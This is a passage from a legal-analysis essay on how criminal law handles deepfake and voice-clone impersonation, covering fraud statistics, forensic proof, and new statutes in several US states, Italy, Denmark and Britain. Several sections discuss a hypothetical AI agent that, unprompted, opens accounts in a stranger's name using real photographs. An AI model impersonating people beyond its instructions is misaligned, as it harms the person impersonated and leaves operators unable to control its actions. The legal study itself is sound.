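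The table does not include England and Wales. English prosecutors can prove fraud without saying how the defendant produced the lie, so a conviction for a cloned-voice scam may be recorded simply as fraud.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints of online crime from the public, and first counted those involving AI separately in its 2025 report. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of about a million complaints mentioned AI. Those complainants reported losing $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses, including $632 million to investment fraud. "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, are the closest match to test case 1 and accounted for just over $5 million.

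IC3's analysts apply the AI label only if the person complaining mentioned AI, so they miss cases such as a mother who never suspected that her son's voice was a clone. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls the total a minimum. That is probably right for AI-assisted fraud as a whole, but not for identity deception, because the label also covers chatbots that write scam emails and might cover sham trading platforms that advertised an AI product. IC3 separately lists $797.9 million in losses to people posing as government officials, a category based on the role the impostor claimed, not the technology used. All of these figures come from complaints, so they don't show how many offenders prosecutors charged.

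India's National Crime Records Bureau counts cases that police have formally registered, and most complaints never get that far. People made about 2.27 million complaints to the national cybercrime portal in 2024, according to Lokmat Times' *22.68 lakh cyber crimes registered* (2025) (a lakh is 100,000). Police turned only 2.43% of the portal's complaints into cases, according to Rizwan's *Cybercrime Surges 18% In 2024 As Fraud, Impersonation Cases Rise* (2026). Police registered 101,928 cybercrime cases that year, including those that victims took straight to a police station.

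Case counts reflect police practice as much as crime. Bengaluru registered 17,561 cybercrime cases in 2024, of which 16,657 were for cheating by personation under section 66D of the Information Technology Act. Kolkata, another of India's largest cities, registered 21 cybercrime cases of any kind. In *NCRB Data On Cyber Crimes Dated, Not Indicative Of True Picture*, Jain (2025) quotes a police trainer in Telangana who attributes the state's high numbers to a policy of registering every complaint. Section 66D also covers a lot of fraud that doesn't involve AI, such as calls from people posing as police officers.

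The bureau normally counts a case once, under its most serious offence, so the Kozhikode fraud may appear in its tables only as cheating, the most serious of the three offences police cited.

The bureau published 2023 outcomes for each offence in 34 mid-sized cities, excluding Bengaluru. The figures below come from OpenCity's *Police Disposal of Cyber Crime Cases (Crime Head-wise) in Metropolitan Cities* and *Court Disposal of Cyber Crime Cases (Crime Head-wise) in Metropolitan Cities*. A charge sheet is the document Indian police use to send a case to court.

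| 34 Indian cities, 2023 | Identity theft (section 66C) | Cheating by personation (section 66D) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations finished | 219 | 101 |
| Charge sheets filed | 112 (51.1%) | 64 (63.4%) |
| Cases before the courts | 348 | 425 |
| Trials completed | 16 | 7 |
| Convictions | 8 | 1 |
| Cases awaiting trial at the end of the year | 329 | 416 |

The official conviction rates are 50% for identity theft, based on 16 trials, and 14.3% for personation, based on seven. At seven trials a year, the courts in these cities would need almost sixty years to hear the personation cases already waiting. Personation may have fewer convictions because cheating is harder to prove, or the difference may be chance.

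Rates vary widely among the largest cities and individual states. Bengaluru's police filed charge sheets in 24.2% of cybercrime cases in 2024, according to The News Minute's *Bengaluru records 17,561 cybercrime cases in 2024, highest among metro cities again*. The Goan reports that Goa's courts convicted nobody of cybercrime that year and had 95 cases pending.

The Tribune's *Only 1.6% conviction rate in 2 yrs amid surge in cybercrime cases* calculates its rate by dividing 2,706 people convicted by about 167,000 cases registered between 2020 and 2022. The rate mixes people with cases and counts every unfinished case as a failure, so it is better evidence of delay than of how often prosecutors lose.

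The Indian tables have no category for AI. Jain mentions 36 cases in 2023 that involved deepfakes of women or children, but the bureau's tables for cities use the heading "Defamation/Morphing", so the 36 probably include hand-edited photographs. The general crime figures also don't show how often police use the forgery sections. The Wire's *Crime Rate Fell 6% in 2024* gives one total, 192,382 cases, for forgery, cheating and fraud.

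Jonathan Fisher's review estimates that only one in 100 reported frauds in England and Wales is resolved through the criminal justice system, Rozenberg reports. The estimate covers all fraud, and Fisher did not calculate a separate rate for AI. It also leaves out the many frauds that victims never report. A briefing by the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, compares 3,641 charged cases with an estimated 4.1 million frauds a year, or fewer than one in a thousand.

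Police records are a poor guide to the methods fraudsters use. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports in *What we found* that staff initially put between a quarter and a third of fraud records under a single catch-all code. A team then sorts these records by hand where it can. City of London Police and the Home Office told the regulator they knew the counting rules were too complex and no longer fit for purpose.

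### Finding the person

Most cases end before anyone has to interpret a statute. The Home Office's *Attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime*, which followed more than 3,000 reports from 2013, identified four stages at which cases drop out, starting when the victim first reports the fraud. India's national figures show how many cases drop out later. Dataful's *NCRB* records that police finished 60,618 cybercrime investigations in 2023 and filed charge sheets in 20,526. They closed another 37,297, about three in five, because they accepted that a crime had happened but could not trace the offender or lacked evidence.

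Many offenders are in another country. In a progress letter published in January 2026, Fisher named overseas offenders and the volume of digital material among the structural limits on enforcement. The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia, some of which force trafficked people to work as scammers. Identifying the person on a call may therefore lead police to another victim and not to the organisers. Extradition requires a named suspect and a co-operative government, and the conduct must usually be a crime in both countries. The case against Nazarenko, whom Romania extradited to New York, met all these conditions.

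Bank records often identify someone other than the fraudster. The Hong Kong loan gang allegedly opened its bank accounts with stolen identity cards, and the records for such accounts show the card owners' names. Other fraudsters use the accounts of "money mules", people who let criminal proceeds pass through their own accounts. Rozenberg reports that Fisher wants a minor offence specifically for mules. Police can find mules from bank records, and under such an offence prosecutors might not have to prove what the mule knew about the original lie.

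Delay makes tracing harder because phone and internet companies eventually delete many of their connection records. Spotlight on Corruption's *Take the fight to the fraudsters, says Fisher review* reports Fisher's finding that fraud cases take eight times as long as the average criminal case to reach a charge. Victims may gain more from calling their bank quickly. IC3's recovery team asked banks to freeze $1.16 billion in stolen transfers in 2025, and they froze 58% of it without needing to know who the thief was.

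Police completed an investigation of Dazhon Darien over the fake recording of the Pikesville principal, Eric Eiswert, and their charging documents link Darien to the recording in several steps. Eiswert denied having said the words. An analyst at the University of Colorado Denver, working under contract to the FBI, found traces of AI-generated content and background noise that a person had added afterwards. A second analyst, at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together with unidentified software.

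The police then traced the recording to Darien. Account records connected the sender's email address to him, and logs from the school's network showed that he had searched for OpenAI's tools and used Microsoft's Bing chatbot in the weeks around the recording's release. The school's inquiry into a payment to his roommate gave him a motive.

The account records are good evidence of who sent the email, but somebody else could have made the recording. The searches show only an interest in AI, since the Bing chatbot does not clone voices. For the offence of disrupting a school, sending the recording was enough. A forgery charge in England would have required proof that Darien made the recording, or at least that he used it knowing it was false. Because he entered an Alford plea, no jury had to weigh this evidence. If the sender had used a prepaid phone in another country, the police would probably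 have got no further than the email address.

### Proving that a recording is synthetic

Prosecutors often do not need to prove that AI was involved, because other evidence can prove the deception. Venu Kumar, whose face appeared in the Kozhikode call, can testify that he never made the call, and a passport office can confirm that it never issued a particular passport.

Technical evidence becomes important when people do not believe the imitated person's denial, as happened to Eiswert, or when that person has died. It is also necessary where the offence depends on how the imitation was made, as in Taiwan. When a defendant dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake, technical evidence is needed to show that the recording is real.

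An automated detector's score is unlikely to be enough. American federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, and they may consider its known error rate. That rate is hard to state when it varies between generators, as Shykula and colleagues found. The Pikesville analysts pointed to specific features, such as splices and added noise, which are easier to test in court because another expert could look for them in the same file.

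Messaging apps compress recordings, which can degrade them, and often strip out the data that show when and on what device they were made. Indian courts require a certificate with an electronic copy, and since 2024 the certificate has had to include a hash value, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching code shows that the police copied the file accurately, but not whether a microphone or a model produced the sound. Persis Sidhva, a lawyer who works with victims of online abuse, told Jain that police were not equipped even to manage the chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence.

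### What the record leaves out

Prosecutors choose which cases to publicise. When the US Department of Justice announced Sanchez's sentence, the acting US attorney in Miami said it reflected a commitment to "holding accountable those who exploit emerging technologies". Prosecutors have much less reason to announce cases they decline, and they cannot publicise complaints they never receive. A collection of announced cases therefore makes existing offences look more effective than they are.

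Newspapers have a different bias, because they report arrests for deepfakes but may not report a discharge three years later. This probably explains part of the imbalance in the table. Police also describe a fraud as a deepfake before any expert has tested the recording, and a defendant who pleads guilty to cheating has no reason to contest the description, so some of the cases may involve less AI than reported.

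The largest omission from criminal statistics is conduct that fits no offence. London's police decided that the fake Sadiq Khan recording was not a crime, so there was no charge or outcome to count. The statistics also miss some victims who avoid the police, even if they have a valid criminal complaint. Nakul Gandhi, an Indian lawyer, told Jain that people depicted in deepfakes or intimate images often prefer to ask a high court to order the material removed, because the court can act almost immediately.

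### Weak enforcement or a gap in the law

A low conviction rate does not in itself show that the law is inadequate. Hardly anyone disputes that the Fraud Act covers a scammer who clones a voice to get money, yet about 99 in 100 reported frauds in England and Wales go unresolved. The share resolved was already very low before voice cloning was cheap. The Police Foundation's *More than just a number* found that police recorded 277,561 frauds in 2017–18 and that 8,313 cases ended in a charge, caution or similar outcome, about 3%. The two figures may count outcomes differently, but neither can be blamed on the definition of fraud. An opinion article in the Law Gazette attributes the low rate to decades of underfunding, including the break-up of regional police fraud squads.

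As a rough estimate from the Indian figures, a defect in the law can explain at most one in twenty of the cybercrime investigations that police finished in 2023. Of those 60,618 investigations, 2,795, or just under 5%, were neither charged nor closed as untraced. These must include false complaints as well as any cases that police dropped because the conduct turned out not to be a crime. But police register a case only if they think the complaint describes an offence, so the estimate leaves out complaints that they turned away at the start. It also covers all cybercrime, and the proportion could be higher for deepfakes.

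Cases in which the police had found the person responsible are more revealing, because what happened next depended on the offences available. The table includes four such people in the United States. Sanchez and Nazarenko wanted money, and prosecutors had serious federal offences that fitted their conduct well. Kramer and Darien were not accused of faking a voice for money. Prosecutors lost the case against Kramer and won the case against Darien only on the charge of disrupting a school.

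Four cases cannot prove a pattern, but the results are what one would expect from the wording of the offences. In the Arup fraud, by contrast, Hong Kong prosecutors have an offence that fits but had no named suspect in June 2024, so a new offence would not have helped them.

Records of reports, charges and convictions cannot show whether existing offences cover identity deception by AI agents. If nobody has been charged over an account that an agent opened in a stranger's name, that may be because such cases are rare, because the stranger never found out, or because the police found an operator who had no guilty mind.

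## New offences written for synthetic impersonation

Most of the laws passed against synthetic media since 2025 define a forged likeness and punish people who spread it with a harmful purpose or result. Older personation offences target people who claim to be somebody else, so they can miss a fake recording presented as a leak. Most of the new laws apply whether the distributor poses as the speaker or as someone who secretly recorded the speaker.

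Pennsylvania's *Act 35* (2025) created the offence of digital forgery. It covers computer-generated pictures and audio that closely resemble genuine ones of a real person, misrepresent that person's appearance, speech or behaviour, and would probably deceive a reasonable viewer or listener. The maximum sentence is five years, or seven if the fake is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal.

Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) added a similar definition to the state's criminal impersonation offence, with a maximum sentence of just under a year in jail. BakerHostetler's *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes* (2025) calls it the first American law to cover every malicious deepfake, not just sexual or political ones. That is open to dispute, because New Hampshire made it a felony in 2024 to use a deepfake to embarrass, defame or financially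 harm the person shown.

In Maryland, where the fake recording of the school principal Eric Eiswert circulated, legislators first proposed an offence in 2025 as House Bill 1425, according to UMBC's list of the state's deepfake bills, *Maryland General Assembly*. The bill did not pass, but the governor signed its successor, *Senate Bill 8* (Maryland General Assembly, 2026), in May 2026. The new law extends the state's identity-fraud statute to people who, with fraudulent intent, use AI or a deepfake to cause harm by impersonating or falsely depicting someone, or to create false records.

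Article 612-quater of Italy's Criminal Code punishes anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by spreading, without consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could pass as genuine. The sentence is one to five years. Denmark has chosen copyright law instead of a new crime, with a bill that would let people object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice.

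The table also includes Britain's offence of creating intimate deepfakes, which does not depend on deceit at all.

| Law | Status | Must the fake show a real person? | Required intent | Must the defendant know it is synthetic? | Must harm occur? | Satire and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | In force since September 2025 | Yes | To defraud or injure anyone, or help somebody do so | Enough that they reasonably should know | No | No named exception, but excludes constitutionally protected activity. Reasonable notice that the item is fake is a defence |
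| Washington | In force since 27 July 2025 | Yes | To defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose | Probably enough that they reasonably should know | No | Exceptions for both |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Yes for a "deepfake representation", no for false records | Fraudulent intent, plus a purpose such as causing harm or obtaining something of value | Probably | Unclear for impersonation, no for false records | No named exception |
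| Italy | In force since 10 October 2025 | Disputed | Intention that covers the harm | Yes | Yes | No named exception |
| Denmark | Bill introduced October 2026 | Yes | None in the earlier draft | Not in the earlier draft | No | Satire and social criticism, with a limit for dangerous misinformation |
| UK, intimate images | In force since 6 February 2026 | Yes, an adult | To create the image | Follows from creating it | No | Reasonable excuse is a defence |

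### How the American definitions work

Washington's law requires the fake to be "indistinguishable" from a genuine recording but does not specify who must be unable to tell them apart. A forensic analyst often can. Müller and Choong's volunteers detected more than half of the commercial voice clones, which a defence lawyer could cite as evidence that ordinary people can tell them apart too. A court could avoid the problem by asking only whether a reasonable person would be fooled, but the definition already contains that test separately. Pennsylvania's "closely resemble" standard is easier to prove.

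Maryland also uses "indistinguishable", meaning that an ordinary person would take the image to show an actual person. This wording mentions only images, although the definition of a deepfake representation includes audio recordings. Prosecutors can avoid this problem in voice-cloning cases because using "artificial intelligence" to impersonate somebody is another way to commit the offence.

The definitions in Pennsylvania, Washington and Maryland all refer to audio recordings, but a fraudster who speaks through voice-conversion software plays no recording. The same problem defeated the forgery charge in the Prestel hacking case. Pennsylvania and Washington cover any forged "visual representation", so on a fake video call the offence would cover the swapped face but might not cover the altered voice. Maryland's definition has alternative wording that covers both. Italy's article lists "voices",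 which need not be recorded.

Pennsylvania's digital forgery offence probably does not cover a clip that never leaves its maker's laptop, because the definition of a forged likeness requires somebody to have distributed it without the subject's consent. The conduct element is awkward because it applies to a person who "generates or creates and distributes" a forged likeness as genuine. Those words alone could make generating a clip enough, as in English forgery.

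The same statute does not apply to "a provider or developer of any technology" used to make the fake, whatever that provider or developer knew. The exemption would protect an ordinary voice-cloning company but, read literally, it would also protect a service built for fraudsters or a fraudster who wrote the cloning program. Against those last two, prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary fraud, conspiracy or theft charges. Washington's narrower exemption protects online services and telecommunications companies only from liability for content that somebody else provided.

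### Pennsylvania and Maryland applied to the test cases

Test case 1, the cloned voice that obtains money, was already a crime in both Pennsylvania and Italy. Pennsylvania's new offence applies if the fraudster plays a saved clip, because the clip imitates a real person and the fraudster intends to defraud. The prosecution would have to argue that playing a clip to one listener counts as distributing it. The wording of Italy's offence seems to settle the equivalent point, since Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, notes that giving the content to a single third person can be enough.

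Maryland's offence also covers test case 1, because the fraudster causes economic damage to one person by impersonating another. The maximum sentence is five years with one victim and ten with two or more. Under the older part of the same statute, a person who assumes another's identity to obtain $100,000 or more faces up to 20 years. Maryland prosecutors would therefore have reason to prefer the older provision for a fraud the size of the Sanchez case.

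Pennsylvania's offence does not cover the generated passport in test case 2, because its definition requires an "actual and identifiable individual". Maryland's offence fits better because it punishes using AI, with fraudulent intent, to create or distribute false records in order to obtain a "service, or other thing of value". A bank account is a service, the passport holder need not exist, and no human has to look at the image. The prosecution would still have to show that an image file is a record, but that is easier than showing that it is a passport. Even before the amendment, Maryland's identity-fraud statute applied to people who assumed the identity of "a fictitious person".

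The new offences matter most in test case 3. Whoever made the fake Sadiq Khan recording distributed a forged likeness "as genuine", which satisfies that part of the Pennsylvania offence. The prosecution must also prove an intention to injure. The statute does not define injury, so the argument in *Golb* about damage to reputation could arise again. Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Pennycuick Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams Signed into Law*, the sponsor's announcement, lists damaged reputations and disrupted politics among the problems the law addresses, which helps the prosecution. A maker who wanted only to start an argument might still avoid conviction.

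Maryland defines harm as physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damage, so damage to reputation alone does not count. Eiswert could probably show serious distress, so prosecutors in a case like his could now charge a felony. A politician who shrugs off a fake probably could not show that distress. A voter who stays home after a call like Steven Kramer's suffers none of the listed harms, so this offence does not protect elections as such.

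Maryland prosecutors must also prove "fraudulent intent". An intention to deceive is probably enough, because the same bill makes it an offence to assume another's identity with fraudulent intent to harass, intimidate or coerce, purposes that often involve no gain. If fraudulent intent meant wanting to gain something, the amendment would not cover people who fake a recording out of spite.

Victims can also sue in Maryland over the AI offence and ask a court to stop the conduct.

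### An operator who did not know

None of these offences covers an operator who never suspected that an agent would impersonate someone. In Pennsylvania and Washington, a defendant can be guilty if they "reasonably should know" that the item is fake, but they must also intend to defraud, injure or harass someone, or to pursue another unlawful purpose. The operator in test case 4 asked for a task to be done and had no such intent.

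The "reasonably should know" standard affects people who pass on fakes. Suppose a teacher who dislikes a principal forwards a damaging recording, hoping to get the principal dismissed, and fails to notice obvious signs that it is synthetic. Pennsylvania could convict the teacher if getting someone dismissed counts as injury. Washington's wording is less clear, because the defendant must "knowingly" distribute a forged likeness and must also know, or reasonably should know, that it is not genuine. Under the ordinary grammatical reading the Supreme Court applied in *Flores-Figueroa*, the defendant would have to know that the likeness was forged, which would make the second condition redundant. A Washington court would probably prefer a reading that gives both conditions some effect.

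Test case 4 shows a second weakness. The agent used the stranger's name and real photographs, neither of which is a forged likeness. In Pennsylvania, Washington and Italy, the new offence would therefore not cover even an operator who ordered the impersonation, unless the agent also altered the photographs or generated new ones. Prosecutors would have to rely on older offences. Maryland's provision is wider because its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that make decisions affecting "real or virtual environments", as an agent does when it fills in an application. But the provision applies only if the operator knowingly and wilfully uses the AI to cause harm or create false records.

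Italy has gone furthest towards punishing carelessness, though its new offence would not normally cover impersonation. Rinaldini describes a decree that the Italian government approved in August 2026 but had not published in the official gazette when the article appeared in September. The decree creates an offence of failing to take safety measures or provide human oversight for a high-risk AI system. Gross negligence is enough for liability, but carries a reduced penalty. The failure must also put life, personal safety, public safety or national security in concrete danger. A dating profile or bank account in a stranger's name does not normally do that, and the offence does not cover private users.

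The decree also makes companies liable for the deepfake offence, and under existing Italian law a company can be liable even when nobody can identify the individual offender. That would help prosecutors if several employees had configured an agent and each blamed the others. But article 612-quater requires intention, so they would still need to show that one of the employees had committed the offence deliberately. Rinaldini warns courts against reading the negligence offence so widely that it becomes liability without fault.

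### Harm as part of the offence in Italy

Under article 612-quater, a convincing fake that harms nobody is not a completed offence. Vaccari (2025), in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell’intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*, explains that prosecution normally requires a complaint from the victim. No complaint is needed if, for example, the victim is a public authority targeted because of its functions, or a person unable to protect their own interests because of age or infirmity.

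Commentators disagree about whose harm counts. Rinaldini treats the person depicted as the victim. Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull’intelligenza artificiale*, argues that the article protects a new right, held by anyone who receives the fake, not to be deceived or adversely influenced by AI. On his view, the mother in test case 1 is a victim because she lost money, and her son's rights are a separate matter. His view would also allow a prosecution over an invented person like Anna, if her voice notes led somebody to lose money. He supports this by reading "falsified" to include content that AI creates from nothing, since "altered" already covers changes to genuine material.

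Picotti would also read harm broadly, so that it need not be financial. But the prosecution must prove that spreading the fake caused the harm and that the defendant intended it, and he thinks both are difficult to prove when an AI system has contributed something of its own. He contrasts the article with a 2024 European Union directive on violence against women, which requires countries to punish people who publish sexual deepfakes that are *likely* to cause serious harm. Because the Italian article requires actual harm, he suggests that the legislature may have to amend it to comply.

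Italy's reform also deals better with a call like Kramer's. An existing offence punishes anyone who uses violence, threats or deception to stop people exercising a political right. Vaccari reports that the new law raises the sentence from 1–5 years to 2–6 years if the offender uses AI. The offence protects voters directly, so it does not matter whether the imitated politician is a candidate or suffers any harm.

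### Consent instead of deceit

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the British offence of creating a "purported intimate image" to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits it by intentionally creating an image that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, without that adult's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The government brought it into force on 6 February 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated undressed pictures of real women. The prosecution need not prove that anyone believed the picture was real, that the maker wanted to cause distress, or that anybody else saw it.

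The offence avoids most of the difficulties with older law because it criminalises making the image without permission, even if the image is labelled "AI-generated". A reasonable belief in consent is a defence, so someone who is careless about consent can be guilty, but someone who does not know the image exists cannot. If an agent generated such an image without being asked, its operator would not have intentionally created it.

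A consent rule is easier to defend for intimate images than for faces and voices in general, since hardly anyone needs to make a sexual image of an unwilling person to report news or criticise the powerful. Satirists and journalists often use people's likenesses without permission, so laws that extend the rule to ordinary likenesses need exceptions for such uses.

France's Criminal Code punishes spreading algorithmically generated images or words of a person without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), a summary by the EU advice service IP Helpdesk. The fake Khan recording would fall within the offence without proof that its maker wanted to hurt Khan or cause disorder. But so would a flattering, unlabelled AI imitation of a singer that a fan posted for pleasure.

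The draft that Denmark notified to the European Commission had a longer exception, which covered imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. That limit would stop someone from defending a fake emergency announcement as a joke, but platforms would have to judge how dangerous a piece of satire is. The draft protected everyone, including foreigners, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that protection would last until 50 years after the imitated person's death.

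The rules in that draft would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, but the government did not introduce the bill until October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, hoped the rules would take effect at the new year. Somebody had turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent.

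The Danish rule is mainly meant to get fakes removed. It would make unauthorised imitations illegal, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets people notify platforms of illegal content. Olson (2026), a lawyer in private practice, presents it as a takedown tool for individuals in the December article *Denmark's unique deepfake law*. The rule would help someone in Khan's position faster than a prosecution, and nobody would have to identify the maker. It would do little about test case 1, where the fraudster plays the clip privately to one person, so there is nothing for a platform to remove.

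Denmark's choice of copyright law has attracted criticism. The copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz called the plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework, and the minister was asked to respond to him in a question in the Danish parliament's culture committee papers (Folketinget, *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*). According to the question, copyright normally encourages people to share work by letting owners license it, whereas the plan is meant to stop sharing. If the right can be licensed, a young performer might also sign a contract giving up control of their voice before knowing what it is worth.

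### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has made one kind of synthetic imitation a crime. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

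Among the broader proposals, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI and punish people who use AI to impersonate federal officials. The wire fraud statute and section 912 already cover most of that conduct, so the bill would mainly increase penalties. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in April 2025, would create a new federal right for people to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could enforce this right through civil claims and takedown notices, with exceptions for news, commentary and parody.

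Neither would cover an operator whose agent impersonated somebody unprompted, at least under criminal law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the new offences duplicate old ones

Critics argue that legislatures are punishing the same conduct twice. Their case is strongest for fraud. Pennsylvania already had offences of forgery and theft by deception when it created digital forgery, and the new statute does not make anonymous callers easier to find. Dave Sunday, the state's attorney general, welcomed it as "another tool" but did not suggest that scammers had been escaping prosecution for lack of an offence.

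A new offence can be harder to prove than an existing one. In Italy, prosecutors must show that the defendant used an AI system, so a recording spliced by hand falls outside article 612-quater even if it deceives as many people. A mixed recording like the Pikesville one could lead to disputes about this requirement. Pennsylvania requires a "computer-generated" image, though its wording for sound is wider. Washington's law is the most sensible on this point because it covers any digital alteration.

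Vaccari makes a related criticism of Italy's new general rule that judges should increase sentences when AI served as an "insidious" means, obstructed people's defences or made the consequences worse. Italian law already allowed longer sentences for exploiting a victim's vulnerability and for aggravating a crime's effects. Picotti adds that judges applying the rule in a fraud case may count the same deceit twice, and objects to the habit of answering each new technology with new crimes and longer sentences, because criminal law should be the last resort.

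The new offences overlap with fraud in cases about money, but that does not make them redundant in other cases. Darien's prosecutors had no charge that matched what they said he had done to Eiswert, and Maryland's legislature has now created one. A legislature could have filled that gap and avoided the overlap by leaving fraud alone and punishing only impersonation intended to cause serious non-financial harm. Fisher's proposal in England comes closer to that approach.

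### Free speech and the court rulings

American courts have so far tested deepfake laws mainly in election cases. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned Kamala Harris insulted her own qualifications. California then passed two laws on election deepfakes. One let people sue over deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, and required a label on parody. The other required large platforms to block or label such content. Kohls objected that the parody label, at the required size, would have filled his screen.

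In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez, a federal judge in California, blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025, reasoning that it restricted political speech based on its content, that it went beyond defamation, and that existing claims such as defamation and privacy already protected people from harmful fakes. The duplication argument therefore matters constitutionally, because a state that restricts speech based on its content must usually show that less restrictive measures would not work. He also struck down the platform law, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

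Minnesota makes it a crime to spread deepfakes intended to influence an election. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during its first challenge, brought by Kohls and a state legislator, but did not rule on whether it is constitutional. She found that Kohls was not at risk because his videos were obvious parody, which the law did not cover, and that the legislator had waited too long to sue.

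Pennsylvania's and Washington's laws are better placed to survive a First Amendment challenge than California's was. They punish people who pass off a fake as genuine for a harmful purpose, which is closer to fraud and defamation than to a ban on a kind of political speech, and they don't require a label of a particular size. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Alvarez* leaves room for laws tied to specific harm.

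The phrase "reasonably should know" is the weak point. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish criticism of officials' public conduct unless the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose somebody shares a fake recording of Pennsylvania's governor taking a bribe, believing it is real and hoping to end the governor's career. If "injure" includes damage to a political reputation, Pennsylvania could convict that person for being careless, which *Garrison* does not allow. The exclusion of "constitutionally protected activity" would probably protect the person, but people can't tell from it in advance what is safe to share. Requiring proof that the defendant knew the recording was fake, or consciously ignored the risk, would solve the problem and prevent few deserved prosecutions.

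Washington's exceptions are more useful to a satirist or a newspaper because they name satire, commentary and newsworthy material. The state legislature went further with a civil law that took effect in June 2026. According to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), the law adds forged digital likenesses to the names, voices and photographs that others may not use without consent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* notes that it applies to expressive and non-commercial uses. The firm asks whether a news organisation could be liable for a digital reconstruction of a breaking story, and whether a clear disclaimer would help. It expects a First Amendment challenge.
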